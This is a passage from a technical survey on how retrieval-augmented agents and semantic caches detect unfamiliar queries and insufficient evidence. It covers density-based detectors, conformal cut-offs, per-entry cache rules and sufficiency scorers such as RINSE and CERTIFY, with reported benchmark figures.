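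The covariance matrix needs a lot of data. For 384-dimensional embeddings it has 73,920 separate values to estimate. It also describes a single cloud. If a store covers database faults and web styling, the mean lies between the two groups, and a query about neither may land close to it and look highly typical. A Gaussian mixture avoids this by fitting several clouds:

$$p(z) = \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

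where $\pi_j$ is the share of familiar queries in cloud $j$. The detector flags queries with low density $p(z)$, including those in the empty space between clouds.

Mahalanobis distance and mixture density measure whether a query is unusual, but not whether a stored entry answers it. If a project has fifty notes on SQLite, a query about the stale migration falls in a dense region of SQLite errors, so it looks familiar even if none of the notes answers it.

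### Two recent detectors for text

Averaging can lose the evidence that a text is unfamiliar. A language model produces one embedding per token (a word or piece of a word), and detectors commonly average these into one vector per text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have averages close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can tell them apart.

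AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. It learns $M$ vectors $w_j$ from familiar texts. For each vector, a token $z$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\, w_j \cdot z)$, so tokens that point in the direction of $w_j$ count for more. If $\bar z_j$ is the weighted average for the new text and $\mu_j$ the same average over all the training texts, the distance is

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(w_j \cdot \bar z_j - w_j \cdot \mu_j\right)^2$$

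With $\beta = 0$ all tokens weigh the same, and if there are as many vectors as dimensions, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the detector on a model trained to summarise BBC news. They set the cut-off to accept 95% of familiar texts, which is a false-alarm rate of 5%, and counted how many texts from other sources also got through:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Mean |
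|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbour | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD (a network trained to map familiar texts close to one point) | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

Nearly every method recognises that a chat is not news. The detectors differ most on news from other publishers, which is closest to the training data, and the older methods miss most of it. AP-OOD's gain over earlier methods was much smaller on English-to-French translation. Averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar text, it missed 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method, and on one set of news sentences it missed 94%. Hofmann and colleagues add that it is unclear how well results on particular datasets predict detection of other unfamiliar inputs.

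Ganguly and colleagues use density to screen prompts for harmful content. Their detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It embeds each prompt with three models and computes four features per model from nearest neighbours, such as how many safe prompts' neighbourhoods contain the new prompt. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar points, then scores the twelve features together.

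*Trust The Typical* and AP-OOD both report "FPR95", but they use it for opposite errors. In AP-OOD it is the miss rate at 5% false alarms, and in *Trust The Typical* it is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, the boundary version wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 51.7% for the best of the other systems, the commercial Perspective API. Harmful requests in ordinary wording were harder to detect. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the better version flagged 58.5% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

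Ganguly and colleagues also report a test in which every method, including theirs, had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. They treated the preferred replies in a set of human-rated conversations as familiar and the rejected replies as novel. The two kinds often differed by a phrase or a single word, the cosine similarity between them was above 0.95, and the familiar set contained profanity. An agent's hard negatives also closely resemble familiar cases.

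This detector is also hard to use in an agent that handles one query at a time, because two of its four features measure the new prompt's neighbourhood among other test prompts. The agent would need to keep a batch of recent queries for comparison.

### Conformal calibration

None of these scores comes with a natural cut-off. Conformal calibration supplies one by ranking the new score among scores from familiar cases:

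1. Collect $n$ familiar queries, each with an entry in the store that someone has confirmed to fit. The queries themselves must not be in the store.
2. Run each query through the search that the agent uses, and record its best score $s_i$.
3. Run the new query through the same search to get its best score $s$.
4. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \leq s\}}{n+1}$$

5. Raise the no-match flag if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate that the developer accepts.

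If three of 199 calibration queries score no higher than the new query, then $p = (1+3)/200 = 0.02$. The agent flags the query as novel at $\alpha = 0.05$ but not at $\alpha = 0.01$.

The formula works because, if the new query is familiar and comes from the same source as the other 199, each of the 200 is equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest and so on. The chance that the new query's score is among the lowest four is therefore 4/200, or 2%. Ties can only lower this chance. The scores can follow any distribution, and the method works with any of the scores above, with the sign reversed for distances.

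At $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule flags every query that scores below the tenth-lowest calibration score. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to check claims against retrieved passages. It sets one cut-off for passages that support a claim and another for passages that refute it, and the system abstains if no passage reaches either. If the calibration set is too small for the chosen $\alpha$, the cut-off becomes infinite and every passage gets through. In the example above, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, so the rule would never flag a query at $\alpha = 0.001$. Flagging at that level would require at least 999 calibration queries.

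Most of the work in setting a cut-off is collecting the queries used to calibrate it. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) uses questions that each have a reference answer and a record of the document containing it. It illustrates the method with 5,000 samples from one dataset. An agent's developer could use past tasks in which a stored entry led to a confirmed fix.

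The agent may have stored such tasks, and a query that is already in the store matches itself with a cosine of 1. If all 199 calibration queries do this, every new query with a best score below 1 gets $p = 1/200$, and the agent flags nearly all its work as novel. A partial overlap is harder to notice, but it also raises some calibration scores, which increases the false-alarm rate. Ganguly and colleagues split their reference prompts into two halves for a similar reason, so that a prompt would not count as its own neighbour.

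### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, because calibration uses only familiar queries and doesn't show how novel ones score. If novel queries score just like familiar ones, the detector flags 5% of each and misses 95% of the novel cases, yet the guarantee still holds. The stale migration may well score higher than most of the calibration queries. Its p-value would then be above 0.5, and the detector would not flag it at any sensible $\alpha$.

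The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With sets of 199 queries, the true rate falls between about 3.5% and 6.5% for roughly two sets in three.

The proof assumes that the new query and the calibration queries are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This assumption fails when traffic changes. Hodge and colleagues define a covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to each input the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. For an agent, a new team might start sending terse bug reports. The store still covers the faults, but the reports score lower than the calibration queries did, so false alarms rise above 5%.

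A growing store has the opposite effect. With an exact search, adding an entry can raise a query's best score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. New queries therefore tend to score higher than the calibration queries did against the smaller store. False alarms drop below the promised rate, which looks like an improvement, but misses increase. The developer can correct for this by rerunning the old calibration queries against the current store, as long as none of them has since been added to it.

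Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured how badly an outdated calibration can fail. Semantic caches can label wrong matches as well as right ones, so the calibration limited wrong answers instead of false alarms. They set a conformal cut-off on the first 10% of a stream of prompts, with an error budget of 1% of all queries, and did not update it. The stream was sorted by class, so later prompts differed from the early ones. By the end, the error rate was between 11.4 and 12.5 times the budget.

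### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if novel cases are rare. Of 1,000 cases, let 20 be novel, and let the detector catch 90% of novel cases and wrongly flag 5% of covered ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Novel cases (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Covered cases (980) | 49 | 931 |

Of the 67 flags, 18 are right, which is 27%. An agent that stops to ask a person each time would do so needlessly in almost three cases out of four. In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases is novel, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct flags is

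$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, $f$ would have to fall to about 1.8%. With 200 novel cases in the 1,000, the original detector would be right in 180 of 220 flags, or 82%. The same detector can therefore be a nuisance in a mature project and useful in a new one. (Which trade-off to choose depends on what each error costs.)

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false. When cases come in a batch, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the p-values of the $m$ cases, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $iq/m$, and flags the $i$ cases with the smallest p-values.

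The standard proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, they all come from the same calibration set, so an unlucky set distorts them together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the procedure still works with this kind of dependence. Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers and is commonly used for this, does not work under this dependence.

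The procedure needs far more calibration data than a single test. With 1,000 cases and $q = 0.1$, the $i$-th smallest p-value must be at most $i/10{,}000$. The smallest p-value that 199 calibration queries can give is 0.005, so at least 50 cases would have to reach it before the procedure flagged anything. Even if all 20 novel cases did, only about five covered ones would too, for a total of about 25, and the procedure would flag nothing. With 1,999 calibration queries, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, and only five cases need to reach it. An agent could use this procedure in a nightly review of its tasks, but not when it must decide about each query as it arrives.

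### Cut-offs from another domain

Moving to a different domain can change which detector works best, as well as where its cut-off belongs. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested three scores for deciding when a question-answering system that runs offline on a small device should abstain. One score came from an embedding model, one from a reranker, and one from a model that extracts answers from passages and compares its best answer with the option of no answer. They used SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set in which some questions have no answer in the text, and 1,000 queries from MS MARCO.

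| Score | AUROC on SQuAD | AUROC on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Reranker relevance | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Question-answering margin | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The two relevance scores were poor at separating SQuAD's answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the same topics. The unanswerable questions are the "on topic but lacking the needed fact" kind of misfit, so high relevance scores are expected for them.

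The order reverses on MS MARCO, probably because the question-answering model was trained on SQuAD and the reranker on MS MARCO, and each did best on its own dataset. A developer who had tested only on SQuAD would have chosen the worst of the three for MS MARCO. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis wrote down their expectations before measuring and report this as a negative result.

A new cut-off would not have closed these gaps in AUROC. Calibration in the agent's own domain helps to compare the candidate scores on cases like the agent's, and then to set the cut-off for the best one. For devices without a network connection, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend shipping the thresholds, or the data to set them, with the documents.

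### Semantic caches

Wrong matches are easier to measure in a semantic cache than in an agent's stored lessons, where it is often hard to tell afterwards whether a lesson misled the agent. When the cache declines to reuse an answer, the language model writes a new one, and comparing the two shows whether reuse would have been right. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription", which score as highly similar but need different answers. In the paper's tests, caches with a loose fixed threshold served a wrong answer on 11% to 34% of requests. The real rates are probably lower, because a human check found the benchmarks' labels unreliable at high similarity.

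Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. Cui and colleagues tested fixed thresholds on five streams of prompts, each with error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A threshold of 0.97 stayed within budget in 9 of the 15 combinations, and its worst error rate was 10.3 times the budget. A threshold of 0.99 stayed within budget in 10, and its worst error rate was 5.2 times the budget. Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 also reduced the share of chat prompts that the cache could answer from 65.6% to 32.3%.

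Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, found the cause in 45,000 classification prompts. The similarities of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily, and the best threshold varied widely from one cached prompt to the next. Their system therefore learns a separate rule for each entry. It models the probability $c$ that the cached answer is right as a curve that rises with the similarity $s$:

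$$c(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(s-t)}}$$

where the midpoint $t$ and the steepness $\gamma$ come from that entry's own history of right and wrong matches. The system then calls the language model with some probability $e$ and reuses the cached answer otherwise. If $\delta$ is the error budget and a new answer counts as correct by definition, the requirement is

$$e + (1-e)\,c \geq 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e \geq 1 - \frac{\delta}{1-c}$$

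If at most 1% of responses may be wrong, the system can reuse a stored answer that is right with probability 0.95 in one case out of five, since 20% × 5% = 1%. It can reuse the answer half the time if that probability is 0.98, and always if it is 0.99 or higher. Because $c$ is estimated from few observations, the system uses a pessimistic value. Schroeder and colleagues report that the system stayed within its error bounds, with up to 12.5 times the hit rate of the methods they compared it with and up to 26 times fewer errors. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, and it depends on the curve fitting well and the stream of prompts being stable.

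Per-entry rules need data on every entry. In tests by Cui and colleagues, vCache did not reuse an entry until it had four labels of its own, and on the three shuffled streams 33% to 64% of its decisions concerned entries with fewer than four. This made it overcautious, and its wrong answers came to only 12% to 55% of the error budget. Their alternative, Surplus, pools evidence across paraphrases of the same question. It sorts queries into 48 bins by estimated risk and allows reuse in the bins, starting with the safest, as long as the estimated total of wrong answers stays within the budget.

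Surplus also checks itself as it runs. For a random share $\phi$ of the queries that it would have answered from the cache, it calls the language model anyway and compares the answers. If $A$ of these audits reveal a wrong cached answer, the estimated number of wrong answers already served is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,A$$

When one query in 20 is audited, each error found stands for 19 that went out unaudited. Because queries are chosen for audit at random, this estimate is correct on average whatever order they arrive in, so it does not need the exchangeability that conformal calibration requires. When the estimated errors exceed the budget, Surplus closes bins.

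Surplus stayed within budget in all 15 combinations, against 14 for vCache, and had 40% more hits on the shuffled streams. But on the stream sorted by class, with a 1% budget, vCache answered more queries from the cache (38.9%, against 36.4% for Surplus).

Other systems change the score. *MVR-cache* (2026) splits prompts into segments and compares several vectors per prompt under vCache's rule. Xin and Abouelseoud add a reranker that checks borderline matches by comparing the new question with the cached answer before the cache serves it. With an off-the-shelf model, the hit rate at the same error rate rose by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points on chat prompts but fell on search queries. Training the model on borderline cases from the same stream raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.88 on chat and from 0.60 to 0.71 on search. But on several years of customer-support messages, where the share of correct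 matches drifted, such training made results worse. A stronger language model could judge the borderline cases, but *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that waiting for it would use up much of the time that the cache saves. That system runs the judge in the background to approve answers for later reuse.

The labels are the weak point of this method for an agent's store. Comparing a cached answer with a new one from the language model shows only whether the two agree, and both may be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) ran a vCache-style cache for agents on tasks where the model alone was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the cache's hits were wrong when checked against the true answers. Labels from task outcomes, such as whether the tests passed after the agent applied a stored fix, avoid that problem but arrive slowly. Many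 lessons in an agent's store will never be used four times, the minimum vCache needs before it reuses an entry.

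## Testing whether retrieved text is enough to answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the fact an agent needs. Chen and colleagues give the example of the question "When was Parasite's director born?" and three short passages. The first names Bong Joon-ho as the director of *Parasite*, the second gives his year of birth as 1969, and the third reports that the film won an award in 2019. The first two together answer the question. If the search returns only the first and third, both are on topic and may well score highly, but the year of birth is missing and the only year in the text is that of the award.

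A sufficiency test takes the question and the retrieved text as input and estimates whether the text contains the answer. It takes more compute than a cut-off on match scores, but it can catch on-topic entries that lack the needed fact. Many of these entries pass a cut-off.

### What counts as enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given that text. The test does not require the correct answer in advance, so an agent can apply it to questions as they arrive. The text also has to settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

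Retrieved text can pass a sufficiency test even if the answer it gives is wrong. Joren and colleagues allow this on purpose, since a running system has no correct answer to compare with. The locked-database entry therefore passes. It fully answers how to fix the error in the log (release the connection), but that answer is wrong for a stale migration. Outdated entries can pass too. Sufficiency tests mainly help with incomplete entries, like the one that explains what migrations are but leaves out the command. They do not check whether the preconditions of a stored fix hold.

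Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways evidence falls short. The passages can cover only part of the question, such as the director's name but not the year of birth. They can also be on topic without answering the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about mistyped addresses and moved pages is highly relevant to that error but does not mention a laboratory. Finally, the facts needed can be spread over several passages, none of which is sufficient alone, so a test has to assess them together.

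### Grading one passage at a time

Corrective RAG was an early attempt to check retrieved text before using it. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned a small language model with 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to score each passage against the question, on a scale from −1 to 1. For PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the system turns the scores into one of three verdicts:

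1. If at least one passage scores above 0.59, the verdict is "Correct". The system cuts the passages into short strips and keeps the relevant ones.
2. If every passage scores below −0.99, the verdict is "Incorrect". The system discards them all and searches the web.
3. Otherwise the verdict is "Ambiguous", and the system uses both sources.

On PopQA, the grader correctly judged the retrieved results 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for the ChatGPT of early 2024, depending on the prompt. When the open model LLaMA 2 wrote the answers, Corrective RAG answered 54.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for plain retrieval.

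One good passage is enough for a "Correct" verdict, so the passages on the director and the award might pass because of the first alone. The grader also learned to judge relevance more than sufficiency, because its positive training examples were passages from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, whether or not they contained the answer.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured how much each word contributed to the grader's scores. In the nine cases examined, the grader mostly matched names. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score of a passage about him and lowered the score of one about mitochondria. Nine cases is a small sample, but the results by question type fit this explanation. "Correct" was the most common verdict for the 40 questions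 about someone's religion, yet the system answered only 5.0% of them correctly, perhaps because the passages were about the right person but didn't mention religion. On a set of science questions, which seldom name a person, the grader returned "Ambiguous" 88.3% of the time.

CoRM-RAG, the system by Liu and colleagues that declines to answer when its best passage scores too low, also grades passages singly. It uses a different target. To make training data, one language model rewrites each question in $K = 5$ ways that add a false belief or a distraction. A second model $M$ then answers each version $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$ with a single passage $d$ in front of it. The passage's score is the share of versions for which that model still gives the right answer $y$:

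$$s_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\!\left[M(\tilde{x}^{(k)}, d) = y\right]$$

A passage that leads to the right answer in four of the five versions scores 0.8. A smaller model, the Evidence Critic, learns to predict this score from the question and the passage. At run time the system drops every passage whose predicted score is below the threshold $\gamma$.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 3,610 questions with added false beliefs or distractions. Accuracy on the questions the system answered was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% when it declined the 20% with the lowest scores, and 78.0% when it declined half. For every 100 questions, declining half leaves 39 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and the system would have answered about 14 of the 50 declined questions correctly.

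The score depends on the model that answered the training questions. If that model could answer a question without the passage, an unhelpful passage could still get a high score. If an answer requires two passages, both may score low on their own.

### Judging the passages together

Joren and colleagues instead gave a large language model the question and all the retrieved text at once. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the original question, answer each one, and then label the text sufficient or insufficient. They checked these labels against human judgements on 115 deliberately difficult cases. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched the human labels in 93.0% of cases when the prompt included one worked example, and in 87.0% without it. With so few cases, the true rate for the better prompt could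 plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 87.8%. It read the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and rated the whole text sufficient if any one chunk was, so it couldn't combine facts from different chunks. Searching the text for the known correct answer reached 80.9%, but an agent can't do this because it doesn't have the answer.

An agent that declines whenever the text is insufficient will miss some questions it could have answered correctly. Joren and colleagues report that the large models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on standard question sets. Some questions allowed lucky guesses, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and for others the model supplied the missing step from memory. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, the five models tested answered only 8% to 23% correctly when the text was insufficient. An agent's store often holds details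 of a single project that no model has seen in training, so a strict rule would probably lose fewer correct answers there than on general-knowledge questions.

As a compromise, Joren and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its own answer. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by up to 2–10%. The benefit was uneven, and for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the fitted weight of the sufficiency label was zero.

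### Twelve models told to say "unanswerable"

One reason to test separately whether retrieved passages are sufficient is that models often answer even when they are not. Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models from seven families, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% (Phi-4) and 99.3% (SmolLM2-135M) of the questions with insufficient passages.

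The more cautious models also refused questions they could have answered. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the cases where the retrieved text was insufficient and refused 27.0% of those where it was sufficient. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the figures were 48.7% and 11.7%.

None of the 12 models is a frontier model, so the rates are not an estimate for the strongest models of late 2026. Training can also make refusal rarer. In *EchoSpec* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence had been deleted, but on only 3–14% after it was trained to search.

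### RINSE: three readers and one score

Chen and colleagues built RINSE to test whether retrieved text is sufficient before any model writes an answer. It runs locally and adds up scores from three small components, called readers, one for each way the evidence can be insufficient.

**The content reader** checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping windows of four word pieces. For each window, it finds the best match in any one source, both by shared words, with rare words counting more, and with a small reranker. For the passages on the director and the award, the windows about the birth should match poorly. A formula fitted on training pairs combines the window scores into one number.

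**The span reader** looks for a stretch of text that could be an answer. Its 125-million-parameter model scores possible answers in each passage, as well as the option of no answer. The reader subtracts the no-answer score from the best answer's score in each passage and keeps the highest margin.

**The latent reader** looks for evidence that only emerges when the passages are read together. A language model of 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and the five best passages without generating text. The reader takes the model's internal state $z$ at the last token in layer 17 and measures how far it points in a direction $u$:

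$$h = u \cdot \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The direction $u$ is the average difference between the states for sufficient and insufficient evidence in the training data.

The raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, even if none of them contains the answer. The span reader keeps its highest margin, for example, and more passages give it more chances of a high one. RINSE therefore subtracts the score expected for a set of that size before it adds the readers together:

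$$s(q,E) = \sum_{r} \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad c_r(n) = \alpha_r + \beta_r \log(1+n)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $E$ is the set of passages, $|E|$ is the number of passages and $h_r$ is the raw score of reader $r$. The constants $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$ describe how the raw score changes with $|E|$ in the training data. The mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ put the three readers' scores on one scale.

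Suppose the span reader has $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 1.5$, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 2$, and returns a margin of 6. With two passages, the expected score is 2.05, so the reader contributes (6 − 2.05)/2, about 1.98. With 20 passages, the expected score is 4.97 and the contribution falls to 0.52, because a margin of 6 is weaker evidence when it is the best of 20 than when it is the best of two.

The training sets held at most 22 passages, but one test dataset had up to 120, so extending the logarithmic trend that far would subtract too much. For the span and latent readers, Chen and colleagues padded the training sets with passages from other questions and learned a flatter curve for large sets. Together with a change to the latent reader's training, this raised the score on that dataset from 0.673 to 0.773.

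### How well RINSE ranks evidence

Each test pair contains a sufficient text and an insufficient text built from the same example. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the sufficient text higher, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. The table compares RINSE with Self-RAG, whose 7-billion-parameter critic was the best earlier method, and with the study's frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which used the prompt from Joren and colleagues.

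| Dataset | What makes one side insufficient | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A different question | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| New Wikipedia articles | A different question | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| HotpotQA | A replaced passage | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | A replaced passage | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| NeoQA (invented news) | A deleted passage | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
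| IIRC | A different question, often with different passages | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

For each test, Chen and colleagues fitted the content reader, the latent reader's direction and the scaling without data from the test dataset. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one A100 graphics processor, but the slowest 5% of questions took more than 600 milliseconds.

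The averages make the comparison with GPT-6 Luna look clearer than it is. The model returned only yes or no, so it gave both sides the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie earned half a point. A graded answer might have scored higher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same researchers got 0.540 using the long prompt and a yes-or-no label, and 0.664 using a shorter prompt and comparing the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no".

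No single reader is best on every dataset. On NeoQA, the content reader alone scored 0.799, better than all three together. NeoQA's news articles still contain plausible answers after the needed fact is removed, and the span reader scored 0.508, close to chance. But the kind of gap an agent faces isn't known in advance, and leaving out any reader lowered the average over the six datasets.

Chen and colleagues also compared the top five passages from a keyword search with the top five from an embedding search, in 3,149 cases where only one set contained all the needed passages. RINSE averaged 0.813, GPT-6 Luna 0.800 and Self-RAG 0.674.

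All these figures measure how well a method ranks the two sets of passages in a pair, but an agent has only one set and needs a cut-off that works across questions. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE as a gate in front of the 12 models, the models answered on average 51.1% of the cases with insufficient passages, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of the cases with sufficient passages, down from 86.1%. The gate therefore stopped about one in five of the unsupported answers and one in eleven of the supported ones. This is a much weaker result than a developer might expect from a pairwise accuracy of 0.837.

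### Cues that give away the label

A sufficiency check can score well on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to sufficiency. The easiest way to build an unanswerable case is to pair a passage with a question about something else. On SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues found that counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separates such pairs from answerable ones with 0.993 accuracy. The same word count scored 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones the dataset's annotators had written about each passage. A developer who tests a sufficiency check on random pairs of questions and stored entries could therefore get a nearly perfect result from a check that only counts words.

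The benchmark behind RINSE avoids this trap but still has cues of its own. The researchers measured several of them, and for four datasets they also scored RINSE on only those pairs that matched on one chosen property:

| Dataset | RINSE, all pairs | Strongest cue measured | RINSE, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIRC | 0.926 | Number of passages: 0.891 | 0.773 (same number of passages) |
| HotpotQA | 0.853 | Word overlap of the least similar passage: 0.941 | 0.776 (same overlap) |
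| MuSiQue | 0.813 | A classifier that never sees the question: 0.759 | 0.835 (answer's wording present on both sides) |
| NeoQA | 0.773 | A classifier that never sees the question: 0.568 | 0.644 (same number of supporting passages) |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.973 | Word overlap of the least similar passage: 0.939 | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.684 | A classifier that sees only the question: 0.607 | – |

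On HotpotQA, a simple word count beats RINSE. The replacement passage usually comes from an unrelated record and contains a median of 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaces. On IIRC, counting the passages does almost as well as reading them.

Over the four datasets with matched pairs, RINSE averages 0.841 on all pairs and 0.757 on the matched ones. GPT-6 Luna falls from 0.760 to 0.695 on the same pairs, and Self-RAG falls further. RINSE therefore still leads on average after these checks, but its headline score of 0.837 probably overstates how well it recognises sufficiency. The matched pairs may also be harder in other ways, which would make the drop look too large. But each check removes only one cue. In 831 of the 832 matched pairs from NeoQA, for example, the sufficient side still had fewer passages.

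Irrelevant passages lower the score as well. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of every pair, the average score fell from 0.847 (with the passages reordered by keyword score) to 0.804, and the score on IIRC fell from 0.925 to 0.790. An agent's sufficiency test is therefore likely to get worse when it retrieves many passages.

### Naming the missing fact

A single score does not tell an agent what to search for next. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) replaces the overall judgement with a list of requirements. A language model splits the question into these requirements before seeing any evidence. For the *Parasite* question, they would be who directed the film and when that person was born. The system, CERTIFY, searches for the director, puts the name into the next requirement and searches again. A model checks whether each retrieved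 passage states the required fact, and a further check tests whether the passage is about the right person and not a namesake.

The final decision is mechanical. Let $S$ be the facts found so far, and let each rule $r$ have a set of required facts $\mathrm{Req}(r)$ and a conclusion $h(r)$. Starting with $X = S$, the system repeats

$$X \leftarrow S \cup \{\,h(r) : \mathrm{Req}(r) \subseteq X\,\}$$

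until nothing new appears. If $X$ then contains the answer, the evidence is sufficient, subject to the checks on names. Otherwise the system abstains and lists the open requirements. To decide which of two films came out first, for example, a rule requires both release dates. A passage that names both films but dates only one satisfies half of it, so the rule never applies. A model judging the passage as a whole might let it through.

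Zhang and Sun tested CERTIFY on pairs of matched questions, with the deciding fact for one question in each pair deleted from the collection. Where the deleted fact could be traced to a requirement, CERTIFY identified that requirement 87.6% of the time. It also passes on only the passages that its derivation uses. Answers based on these passages were correct 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for answers based on everything it retrieved. Its decisions about whether the evidence was sufficient were about as accurate as a commercial model's on the same evidence. The logic is reliable only if the requirements and the passage checks are right, and language models produce both.

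Google uses a looser version of this idea. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component that reads the retrieved text and a draft answer, then lists what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the system searches again for rashes and adverse events. In one test where it had to choose among four document collections, the system answered 90.1% of the questions correctly. The test compared it only with a single-pass search, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the sufficiency check and how much from planning and repeated searching.

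A correct judgement of the retrieved text is of little use if the agent ignores it. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) judged their search results correctly but rarely stopped searching because of those judgements, even when they could see a running count of useless results. They stopped in line with the evidence once the researchers enforced a step that turned the judgements into a decision. The judgement should therefore control the agent's next step, instead of being added to the prompt as advice.

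## Whether the language model notices the gap itself

Cut-offs and sufficiency tests each add a component to the agent. A developer could leave them out if the language model, which already reads the retrieved text, reliably recognised when the text doesn't fit. The 12 open models instructed to reply "unanswerable" often answered anyway, but the largest had only 32 billion parameters, and a more capable model might do better. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) examines a similar question in 27 models, including several commercial ones.

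### Questions about items newer than the store

DeclineCraft uses the wiki of the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding items and creatures. The models can search 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The facts for the unanswerable questions come from 170 pages created after that date, which the models cannot search.

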